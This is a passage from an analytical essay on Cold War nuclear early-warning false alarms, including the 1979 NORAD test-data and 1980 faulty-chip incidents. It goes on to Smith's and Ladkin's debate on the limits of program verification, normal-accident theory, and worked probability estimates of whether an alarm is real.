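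On 24 November 1961, SAC's controller lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time, and SAC ordered its alert crews to prepare their bombers for take-off. The crew of a B-52 circling near Thule exposed the error by contacting the base and establishing that it was intact. According to Schlosser, investigators traced the failure to a single AT&T switch at Black Forest, Colorado. AT&T had assured the Air Force that it had provided redundant circuits, but some of the most important links had none.

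This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that people assume are independent. Overlooking such a fault can badly distort a risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that three lines are each out of service for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will be out together for one hour in a billion, or about once in 114,000 years. An officer who trusts that figure will reasonably blame an attack when all three go silent. But if the lines share a switch that is out for one hour in 100,000, they will all go silent about once in 11 years.

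To prevent a repeat, engineers had to find out where the cables actually ran rather than rely on a new assurance from the telephone company. Two lines that appear separate on a circuit diagram can still pass through the same building.

### A Soviet radar in training mode, 13 January 1978

Radar crews have to practise, and the most realistic way is to feed a simulated attack to the computers they would use in a war. At one Soviet radar site in the Far East, the combat computer had a training mode, but an alarm from it could still travel up the normal reporting chain. Preventing a false alarm therefore depended on the unit telling its superiors before an exercise.

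On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited the site. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the computer in training mode without notifying the division or the early-warning army above him. According to Podvig, the training data showed a missile attack from China. The radar node generated an alarm, which went to all higher command centres, including the central command post of the General Staff.

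The army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. Podvig does not explain how its officers discovered the mistake or what the army changed afterwards. A similar error occurred 14 months later, in March 1979, when the system processed an American missile trajectory, which crews used for calibration, as if it were real. Neither alarm started the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

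Podvig takes these two cases from a 2003 Russian history of the country's missile defences, and almost no documents on Soviet incidents are public. The details are therefore less certain than those of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, for which memos and logs survive.

### Test data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

NORAD had the same problem on a larger scale. Its warning computers, the 427M system, ran more than 10 million software instructions by 1981, and programmers were still developing the software while the system was on duty. Their arrangements depended on test data staying out of the live displays. NORAD officials had seen the danger and recommended a separate computer for testing. The National Security Archive cites a message in which NORAD's briefers said the request had failed for "lack of funds".

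On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The cause is still unclear. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake, and Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later defence secretary, repeated a version of this in his memoirs. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. In its account, software was testing the 427M computers when the software's data moved "inexplicably" into the regular display. In a cable to NATO, the State Department also denied operator error and said the alarm occurred because part of a test tape was transmitted by mistake.

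The U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, a later official account, describes a scheduled test of new warning software. The test was to use hundreds of artificial launch messages to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system. This account fits the software explanation better than the explanation that a technician picked up the wrong tape. But NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the failure. Nobody has convincingly explained how the data got from the test to the live display.

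The data looked like a real mass attack to NORAD's staff. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm in a memo for President Jimmy Carter, which the White House military aide William Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

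Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The memo is the better evidence because Brown wrote it the same month, but he was also trying to reassure the president that the system had worked.

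Officers at the other command centres caught the error because some of their sensor data did not pass through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed none of the missiles on NORAD's display. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. According to Brown, it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to conclude officially that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and says that the test data were on the operational side for three minutes.

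Brown assured Carter that the Pentagon had eliminated the chance of a recurrence. From then on, nobody was allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. This was weak protection because it relied on people following a procedure, and the Soviet commander had skipped just such a warning in 1978. NORAD later built a separate $16 million test facility away from its headquarters. GAO's auditors concluded that this type of alarm should not recur, because programmers no longer tested software on the live system.

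Four months after Brown's assurance, simulated and real data were mixed up again, in a computer that his new rule did not cover. On 5 March 1980, during tests of a new radar on the US west coast, the computer matched a simulated target to a real one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of warning call, about a minute after the simulation began. The Joint Chiefs did not count this as a valid warning because the radar was not yet in service.

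### The faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other main command posts to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. This tested both the line and the format that NORAD would use in a war, but the design relied on the zeros staying zeros. Senators Hart and Goldwater found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see errors in their outgoing messages.

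The fault was in a multiplexer, which assembled the results of NORAD's analysis into messages. Investigators concluded that a failing chip in it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, apparently at random. Different command posts received different numbers, and none of the numbers came from a sensor.

The first sign appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. Nobody convened a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that its equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. But NORAD had kept no records of these errors before June 1980, so officers could not easily tell whether the new error was part of a pattern.

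The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig pieced together the sequence of events from declassified documents and the senators' report. The sources differ by a minute or so on some of the times.

| Time (US Eastern) | False reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
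| 2:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC: display clears | NORAD reports no detections; SAC crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference |
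| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts. The senators say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier. His view is more convincing, because the call set off preparations for war and the Pacific command plane took off after officers had recognised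 the error.

The fault recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration in the hope of reproducing the error. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines, even though NORAD was already looking for a fault that produced false attack warnings. GAO's auditors list a Threat Assessment Conference for that day, but a White House memo written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers kept the alarm below that level. The memo is probably right, since Podvig's sources also mention only the lower-level conference.

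Gates's memoirs describe a 3 a.m. telephone call that could date from either 1979 or 1980. In his account, Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski means to call the president, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems have detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Podvig links it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. While the date is unsettled, the story is poor evidence of how far up either warning went.

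Newspapers made much of the faulty chip's price, 46 cents, and their headlines made the diagnosis sound more certain than engineers thought it was. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, still concluded that the chip was to blame, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed.

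Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June. If the equipment coded each digit in four bits, as was common, a single wrong bit would turn 0 (0000) into 2 (0010). A 6 (0110) would take two wrong bits, and a 9 (1001) does not contain the bit that makes a 2. The chip may have failed in more than one way, or something else may have been wrong too.

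NORAD's repairs went well beyond the chip:

- Programmers added checks that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. A check on the telephone line alone would not have helped, because the multiplexer had corrupted the message before sending it.
- NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.
- Officers at NORAD got a display of what they were sending to other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.
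- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

The Air Force also audited more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires, and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. Documentation errors are a particular problem for hazard analysis because an analyst who works from a wrong diagram is studying a system different from the one that was built.

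The political scientist Scott Sagan examined both years' alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit that parts of the command system had design problems. This criticism fits their public statements better than the repairs, which did change the design. Sagan also argues that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. An alarm during a test was quite possible, since on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one flew on a path that appeared to threaten the United States.

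Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines is premature if there is no attack but still many steps away from a launch. GAO also said in the same testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false reports, but that they had not stopped.

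### Which kind of omission each case was

Designers can overlook a cause, foresee it but misjudge how it will appear, or foresee it but dismiss it as too rare. Assigning the seven alarms to these groups takes some guesswork, because the original design documents are mostly unavailable. The 1967 storm is the hardest to place because radar engineers knew that the Sun emits radio noise, but the officers who had to interpret the interference seem to have considered only jamming. The 1979 alarm also fits imperfectly, since whoever refused NORAD a test computer may have thought the risk tolerable rather than rare.

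In most of the cases, somebody already had the missing information, but it had not reached the people who designed the safeguards or read the displays.

| Alarm | What people had assumed | Kind of omission | Who knew better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 1960 | Only objects within missile range return a detectable echo | Not listed | Engineers who had bounced radar off the Moon |
| Lost links, 1961 | Separate lines fail together only in an attack | Dismissed as too rare | Probably AT&T's engineers |
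| Solar storm, 1967 | Strong interference at all stations means jamming | Probably not listed | Air Force solar forecasters |
| Soviet training run, 1978 | A unit announces its exercises | Listed with the wrong appearance | The unit's commander |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Test data stay off the live display | Dismissed as too rare, or as tolerable | NORAD officials who had asked for a test computer |
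| Faulty chip, 1980 | A failed part does not produce a readable attack warning | Listed with the wrong appearance | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Radar crews receive notice of research launches | Listed with the wrong appearance | Norway, which had announced the launch |

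## Can a model of the world ever be complete?

In most of the seven false alarms, somebody already had the information that the designers lacked. Even so, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that a more thorough search for such information could not fill every gap in a threat model. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, uses the Moon alarm at Thule as its main example.

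The US Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct. Smith concluded that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm of 1960.

### Smith's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A computer acts on a model. Its designers decide which objects and properties matter, and the program deals with the world only in those terms.
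2. Every model leaves things out. A model that included everything would be too complicated to use.
3. Actions take place in the whole world, including the parts that the model leaves out.
4. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should do. Designers write both in terms of the same model, so the proof cannot reveal whether the model fits the world.
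5. A program with a valid proof of correctness can therefore still do the wrong thing.

Traffic lights show how models can be incomplete. Some lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal. This works for cars, but a bicycle may contain too little to trigger the detector. Smith also once saw the lights change while a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction.

His example of a misleading proof is a program for factoring numbers. The specification asks for two numbers that multiply to give a third. A programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14, which is allowed because nobody thought to exclude 1. After the programmer excludes 1, the program could return −1 and −14, which meets the new specification too. Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, later made the same point in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, where she wrote that formal verification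 "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

Engineers at Thule might have proved that the computer always calculated an object's distance correctly from the time since the latest pulse. Even with a valid proof, the computer would still have placed the Moon within missile range on 5 October 1960.

According to Smith, simulations have the same limitation because programmers build them from a model. If the simulated sky has no Moon, the test cannot reveal a problem with the Moon. A second team might add something the designers left out, but only if they think of it.

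### Ladkin's objections

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, agreed that a proof does not generally guarantee that a program will do what people intend, but he disputed the wider claim that a proof never can.

He first disputed Smith's statement that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel differs from the aircraft in weight and material, and engineers need to know which differences matter. But an abstraction can leave things out without being wrong. A count of five oranges in a bowl ignores nearly everything about the oranges, yet it is exactly right.

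Ladkin is right about this, but the point helps less with early warning than it might seem. "An echo arrived 0.0133 seconds after the latest pulse" is as exact as a count of oranges, but "The object is 2,000 km away" is an inference that holds only if nothing beyond the radar's intended range can return a detectable echo. That assumption covers everything in the sky, so a single overlooked object, such as the Moon, can make it false. Every rule for recognising missiles depends on an assumption of this kind, because it implies that nothing else looks the same.

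Ladkin also borrowed an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If people had access only to their models and never to the world itself, they could not tell whether a model resembled anything. Engineers can tell, so in at least some cases they can describe the world directly. This shows that designers can check any feature they think of, but they may still overlook some. Army engineers observed directly in 1946 that the Moon reflects radar signals, yet Thule's program did not account for it.

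Some programs do have provable requirements, such as a program that finds the largest number dividing two others. Its subject is arithmetic, so faulty hardware is the only thing outside the model that can make the answer wrong. Ladkin handles this by weakening the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the program gives the right answer".

He treats human operators similarly, with a conditional specification that the system will behave as required if the operators follow their instructions. He notes that parts of the flight crew manual for the Airbus A320 have a formal specification. For a warning system, engineers might prove that no alarm based on the satellite alone will reach the leadership if the duty officer rejects every alarm the radar does not confirm. Even a rigorous proof would not show that the officer will follow the rule or that the rule is a good one.

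Designers could apply the same device to the outside world. For Thule, they might have written, "If nothing beyond the intended range returns a detectable echo, the computer reports every distance correctly." They could have written this without listing the exceptions, and a reader who knew of the 1946 experiments could have seen that its assumption was false. Smith observed that attempting a proof often exposes errors, because it forces programmers to state their model explicitly. For an early-warning system, finding those errors may be more valuable than the finished proof.

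Smith's argument holds in a narrower form. His claim about abstraction is too strong, and some programs can be proved to do what their users want. But early warning systems are not among them. Ladkin himself includes early warning among the cases where it may be impossible to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. A threat model might leave out only things that never cause trouble, but its designers could not prove it.

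### Whether the argument applies to people

Smith thought that people, like computers, reason from partial models, so he objected to giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch for much the same reasons he objected to giving the decision to a computer. One remedy he suggested was to use treaty negotiations to slow weapons systems down.

Smith did see a difference in what society expects of people. Nobody expects a soldier's instructions to cover every situation. People rely on judgement for the rest, and a soldier who murders civilians on orders can face a court martial. Smith added that even a responsible person's judgement can be wrong.

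The false alarms support his view. In 1960, officers could consider that Khrushchev was in New York, which the radar's model did not include. However, people made the mistakes in 1961, when they misread dead telephone lines, and in 1967, when they misread solar noise. The solar forecasters who corrected the 1967 mistake had a different model of what could disturb a radar.

A person can catch a machine's error if their model of the world has different gaps from the machine's and they have time to use it. An officer who learned the designers' threat model in training and sees only the designers' display will probably share many of the machine's gaps.

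Smith pointed out that involving people also creates a dilemma for designers. People may catch the system's errors, but designers can then prove less about how the system will behave, because the proof no longer covers everything that happens. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, the design gave operators considerable freedom to intervene, and their actions made the accident worse.

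### Software that nobody can test in a real war

Most software goes into service without a proof that it is correct. Programmers test it, release it when they are finding few enough new errors, and correct the rest as users report them. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that this approach could not work for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles. David Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing.

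The planned software had to detect an attack, track the missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys and direct the interceptors. Parnas doubted that it would work the first time, and he expected no second chance:

- **Testing.** After even a minor change to an aircraft's software, engineers test it on the ground and in flight, and errors still appear in combat. Missile-defence software would face realistic conditions for the first time in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct it.
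- **The enemy.** Programmers have to make assumptions about the missiles and decoys they are trying to recognise. An enemy can change these on the day of battle.
- **The nature of software.** In a system that behaves continuously, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can infer what happens between two tests. Software has no such property, and a small change can produce a completely different result.
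- **Proof.** The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. The missile-defence software also had no reliable specification to prove anything against.

The limit on program length is the weakest of these points, since by 1996 Ladkin could see no inherent reason why large programs should remain beyond proof. But a proof of a large program would still need a specification, and an enemy could make that specification wrong. Unlike the Moon or the Sun, an enemy may look for gaps in the threat model.

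Early-warning software has one advantage over missile-defence software in that it runs all the time. Ordinary events constantly test it for false alarms, and engineers can correct the faults they find. But after a repair, they can see only whether the false alarms stop, not whether the system has become more likely to miss an attack.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Smith and Parnas wrote about software, but the sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about whole organisations. Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, and his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out its two main ideas:

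- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect.
- **Tight coupling** means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few alternatives.

In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before operators understand them. Perrow called the result a system accident. He also called it "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, even if it rarely happens. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately.

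Perrow thought such systems also face a dilemma about who should decide. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is little time and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can understand a strange combination of small faults. He saw no clear solution short of a major redesign, and concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems or sharply reduce them.

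Other researchers replied that some organisations handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations. Such organisations give safety a high priority, look for small errors before they grow, and let experienced staff depart from the rules in an emergency. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan's summary of their theory, that organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" if people design and manage them properly.

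Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces. High-reliability theory should have done well there, because national leaders cared greatly about preventing an accidental war and the military could train and discipline its staff. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found close calls that the public had never heard of. He concluded that normal accident theory explained them better. The abstract *Limits of safety* gives his reasons:

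- Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, because the organisations are so complex.
- When one system fails, others quickly follow.
- People protect the interests of their own part of the organisation, which limits what they learn from accidents.

The false alarms include examples of all three. SAC's supposedly separate telephone lines shared a switch. In 1979, the false data on NORAD's display also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Brown gave an assurance that this could not happen again, but four months later another computer mixed up simulated and real data.

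A history of near misses may show either how lucky people were or how well their defences worked, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Leveson (2019) favours the second reading in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* and attributes the absence of losses from false alarms mainly to conservative engineering.

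One way to choose between these readings is to ask what exposed each error. In 1979 it was largely good design, because other command posts received sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computers. In 1960 it was luck, because Khrushchev was in New York. In June 1980 it was both. The sensors provided an independent check, and by luck the faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts, where a steadier fault might have sent them all the same number.

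Both theories also fit early warning imperfectly. Perrow's system accidents need several interacting failures, but the Moon alone caused a false alarm when no part was broken. High-reliability theory has difficulty with unforeseen inputs, because an organisation can be very good at watching for known dangers and still miss one that nobody has listed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes the theory's proponents as saying that their organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations".

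Leveson and colleagues also question how Perrow classified systems. He put military early warning among the complex and tightly coupled ones, but conceded that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. That would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. For example, air traffic controllers leave enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Air traffic control is therefore safe partly because it is not tightly coupled, which also weakens the case for high-reliability theory.

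In nuclear warning, a false report can spread between command centres within seconds, but the next steps depend on policy. Bomber crews can shut their engines down, and Soviet leaders who had sent the preliminary command still had to wait for explosions. Launch on warning removes that wait, which couples the false report much more tightly to a launch. So even if Perrow is right that false alarms are inevitable, he may be wrong that one must eventually start a war. Dulac and colleagues note that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

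*Machine Failing* (2024) objects instead that both theories neglect how the military acquires its systems. Contractors often write the software with little input from the people who will use it. This may help explain why useful knowledge so often failed to reach the designers of warning systems. But some of that knowledge, such as the Air Force's solar forecasts, was held by a different part of the same service.

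### What 66 years without a launch can show

No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning in the 66 years since the Moon alarm. Statistics can turn this into an upper limit on how often such launches happen. If they occur at a constant average rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is:

P(no launches) = e^(−*rT*)

The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record is:

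*r* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / 66 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5% a year

Carmakers use the same formula, rearranged, to plan test drives. Dividing 3 by the length of the record is a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

The result is an upper limit on the rate of mistaken launches rather than an estimate of it. The record is compatible with a rate of 4.5% a year, which would mean a 74% chance of at least one mistaken launch in the next 30 years. It is also compatible with a rate of one in 10,000 years, which would mean a 0.3% chance. Reducing the upper limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a mistaken launch.

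The calculation can also use alarms instead of years. Adding the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 to the seven described earlier makes eight, none of which led to a launch. If each had the same independent chance *p* of doing so, the highest value that leaves a 5% chance of eight safe outcomes is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight safe outcomes are too few to rule out a 31% chance that the next such alarm will lead to a launch, though they give no reason to think the chance is that high.

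Both limits assume that the risk has stayed the same. This is unlikely, because repairs have changed NORAD's computers since 1980. Toton and Scouras also point out in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* that there are now more nuclear states, whose technology and security vary widely. A good record for the Cold War systems is weak evidence that a new system in another country is reliable.

Secrecy hides the number of dangerous alarms, though it hardly affects the count of launches, since no government could have hidden one. Without knowing how many alarms there were, nobody can tell why there have been no launches, whether because serious alarms are rare or because people handle them well. The eight known alarms are also the famous ones, and there is no reason to suppose that officers handled the unknown ones equally well or badly.

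A mistaken launch could have led to a war that left few people to study the record. Anyone who can study it is therefore more likely to find a peaceful record, whatever the risk was.

### How likely the next alarm is to have a new cause

A different calculation addresses the completeness of the threat model more directly. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good later published, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before:

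P(new cause) ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / total number of events

One way to estimate the chance of another surprise is to set aside each event in turn and check whether its cause appears among the others. If it does not, that event would have surprised someone who knew only the rest. The share of such events is a reasonable guess at that chance.

The answer for the eight alarms depends on how broadly one defines a cause:

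| Grouping | Causes seen once | Estimated chance of a new cause |
|---|---|---|
| Every cause is distinct | 8 | 8/8 = 100% |
| The 1978 and 1979 test-data alarms share a cause | 6 | 6/8 = 75% |
| The Moon, the solar storm and the sunlight behind the 1983 alarm also count as one | 3 | 3/8 = 38% |
| The failed switch of 1961 and the chip of 1980 also count as one | 1 | 1/8 = 13% |

Designers should count two alarms as having the same cause if the same kind of repair would have prevented both. Strictly separating test data from live warnings could have prevented the alarms of 1978 and 1979, so there is a good case for counting them as one cause. A check for distant radar echoes would not have helped with solar radio noise or with a satellite system that classified sunlight as missile exhaust. This favours the estimates of 75% and 100%.

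Those figures still depend heavily on which alarms became famous. A second alarm from a known cause attracts less attention, and historians often treat it as part of the first. Four such episodes have already come up: the Soviet calibration data of March 1979, the simulated target of 5 March 1980, and the chip's false numbers on 28 May and 6 June 1980. Counting them separately gives 12 events, five of which have causes seen only once, so the estimate falls to 5/12, or 42%.

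Counting every false alarm would reduce the estimate much further. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) reproduces a review of Perrow's book that reports several false alarms a day in the early 1980s, usually from weather or birds. This evidence is third-hand and not a reliable count. But even one a day would be about 7,300 in 20 years, and if only five of them had causes that never recurred, the estimate would be under 0.1%.

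The low figure and the high ones describe different groups of alarms. Crews quickly dismiss alarms they recognise, so those that reach senior commanders are more likely to be unfamiliar. The estimate from serious alarms is therefore more relevant to a general joining an emergency conference, although it rests on a handful of cases. Secrecy weakens this estimate further, because the missing Soviet alarms could have had either familiar causes or new ones.

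Repairs distort the estimate in another way, because the method assumes that old causes can recur and engineers try to prevent this. Suppose a system had only nine possible causes of serious false alarms, and engineers permanently removed each one after it caused an alarm. The first eight alarms would all have different causes, and the method would give a 100% chance that the next cause would be new. This would be correct, but only one cause would be left, and it might not produce an alarm for centuries. The first eight alarms could look the same if thousands of causes were left.

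## Independent sensors and the probability that an alarm is real

Officers can establish that an alarm is false without knowing what caused it. On 3 June 1980 they compared the false numbers with data from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and decided within minutes that no missiles were coming. NORAD was still looking for the source of the error when it recurred three days later. This kind of check matters most when the cause is new, because nobody can recognise it.

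The check is stronger if the sensors rely on different physical effects, as the rule of dual phenomenology requires. Hart and Goldwater called this rule a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system.

### Different sensors and duplicate sensors

Adding another sensor of the same type protects against breakdowns, because two radars seldom break down at the same time, but it does little against a cause that affects every sensor of that type. In May 1967, one burst of solar radio noise disrupted all three of the United States' BMEWS stations. A second radar beside the one at Thule in 1960, running the same software, would have received the same echo from the Moon and placed it at the same false distance.

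A cause can produce a false warning on both an infrared satellite and a radar only if it meets two conditions. It must give off heat like a rocket's exhaust in a place from which missiles might come, and it must then return radar echoes from a ballistic path that starts at the same place and time. The Moon fails the first condition because it doesn't look like a rocket engine burning at a launch site, and a gas fire fails the second because it doesn't climb. Requiring both sensors to agree would therefore prevent false alarms from either cause, even if the designers had never thought of them.

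Rockets that are not part of an attack can also meet all these conditions. When Norway launched its research rocket in 1995, a satellite and a radar could both have detected it correctly, and officers would still have had to work out what it was. The same applies to the Soviet missile exercise of 15 March 1980, in which the missiles were real but posed no threat. Dual phenomenology therefore guards against false alarms caused by things that are not rockets, but it cannot show what a rocket carries or why somebody launched it.

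### How many alarms were serious

Hart and Goldwater's report shows how many alarms reached each level of conference call in the 18 months to June 1980.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
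| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most routine calls concerned harmless events picked up by a sensor, or changes in a sensor's position or settings. There was about one Threat Assessment Conference for every 37 calls about a possible threat. The four conferences followed the Mount Hebo radar's error about an old rocket body, the NORAD test data, the Soviet exercise and the faulty chip.

Four serious false alarms in 18 months is a rate of 2.7 a year, but this was an unusually bad period. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses data for 1977 to 1983 in which three years had two Threat Assessment Conferences each and the other four had none, an average of 0.9 a year.

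### From alarm rates to a probability

Let *a* be the average number of real attacks a year and *f* the number of serious false alarms, and assume that the system detects every attack. Over *T* years it will raise *aT* true alarms and *fT* false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is real is:

P(real) = *aT* / (*aT* + *fT*) = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

The 18-month count gives *f* = 2.7. Nobody knows *a*, and all the other inputs below are invented for illustration. Suppose that real attacks come once a century, so *a* = 0.01. An alarm from one sensor then has this probability of being real:

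0.01 / (0.01 + 2.7) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose officers believe an alarm only if a second sensor confirms it. If the second sensor falsely confirms one in 1,000 of these false alarms, independently of the first, *f* falls to 0.0027 a year and the probability rises to 79%.

Finally, suppose that 5% of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. The second sensor will confirm all of those, plus one in 1,000 of the rest:

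*f* = 2.7 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.14 a year

The probability that a confirmed alarm is real drops to 7%.

Improving the second sensor would hardly help. Even if it never made an error of its own, the probability that an alarm is real would rise only from 6.9% to 7.0%, because nearly all the remaining false alarms come from shared causes. To reach 50%, designers would have to reduce shared causes to about 0.3% of false alarms. By the rule of three, to show that they had succeeded, they would need to see about 1,100 serious false alarms, none with a shared cause. At the rate of 1979–80, that would take about 400 years.

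The average false alarm rate for 1977 to 1983 gives higher probabilities, because there were fewer false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is 1% with one sensor, 92% if an independent second sensor also detects an attack, and 19% if 5% of false alarms have causes that affect both sensors. Shared causes still remove most of the benefit of the second sensor.

How high the probability should be before anyone acts depends on the action. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an intelligence analyst who must weigh false alarms against missed attacks by their probabilities and consequences. In a simple version of this choice, an officer should act if:

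P(real) > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Here *F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from failing to act in a real attack. If losing the bombers on the ground would be 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, the threshold is about 0.1%. A single sensor's 0.4% would then justify starting the engines. It is far too low to justify a launch, and even 79% would leave about a one-in-five chance of retaliating for an attack that never happened.

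### Why a crisis makes the same alarm more believable

During a crisis, a real attack becomes a more likely explanation for the same sensor readings. Suppose *a* rises to 1 a year while the crisis lasts, giving an 8% chance of an attack in 30 days.

| Evidence | Peacetime, *a* = 0.01 | Crisis, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.4% | 27% |
| Second sensor with independent errors | 79% | 99.7% |
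| Second sensor, 5% of false alarms with a shared cause | 7% | 88% |

Officers make a similar judgement informally. In November 1979, relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this made people sceptical of the warning from the start.

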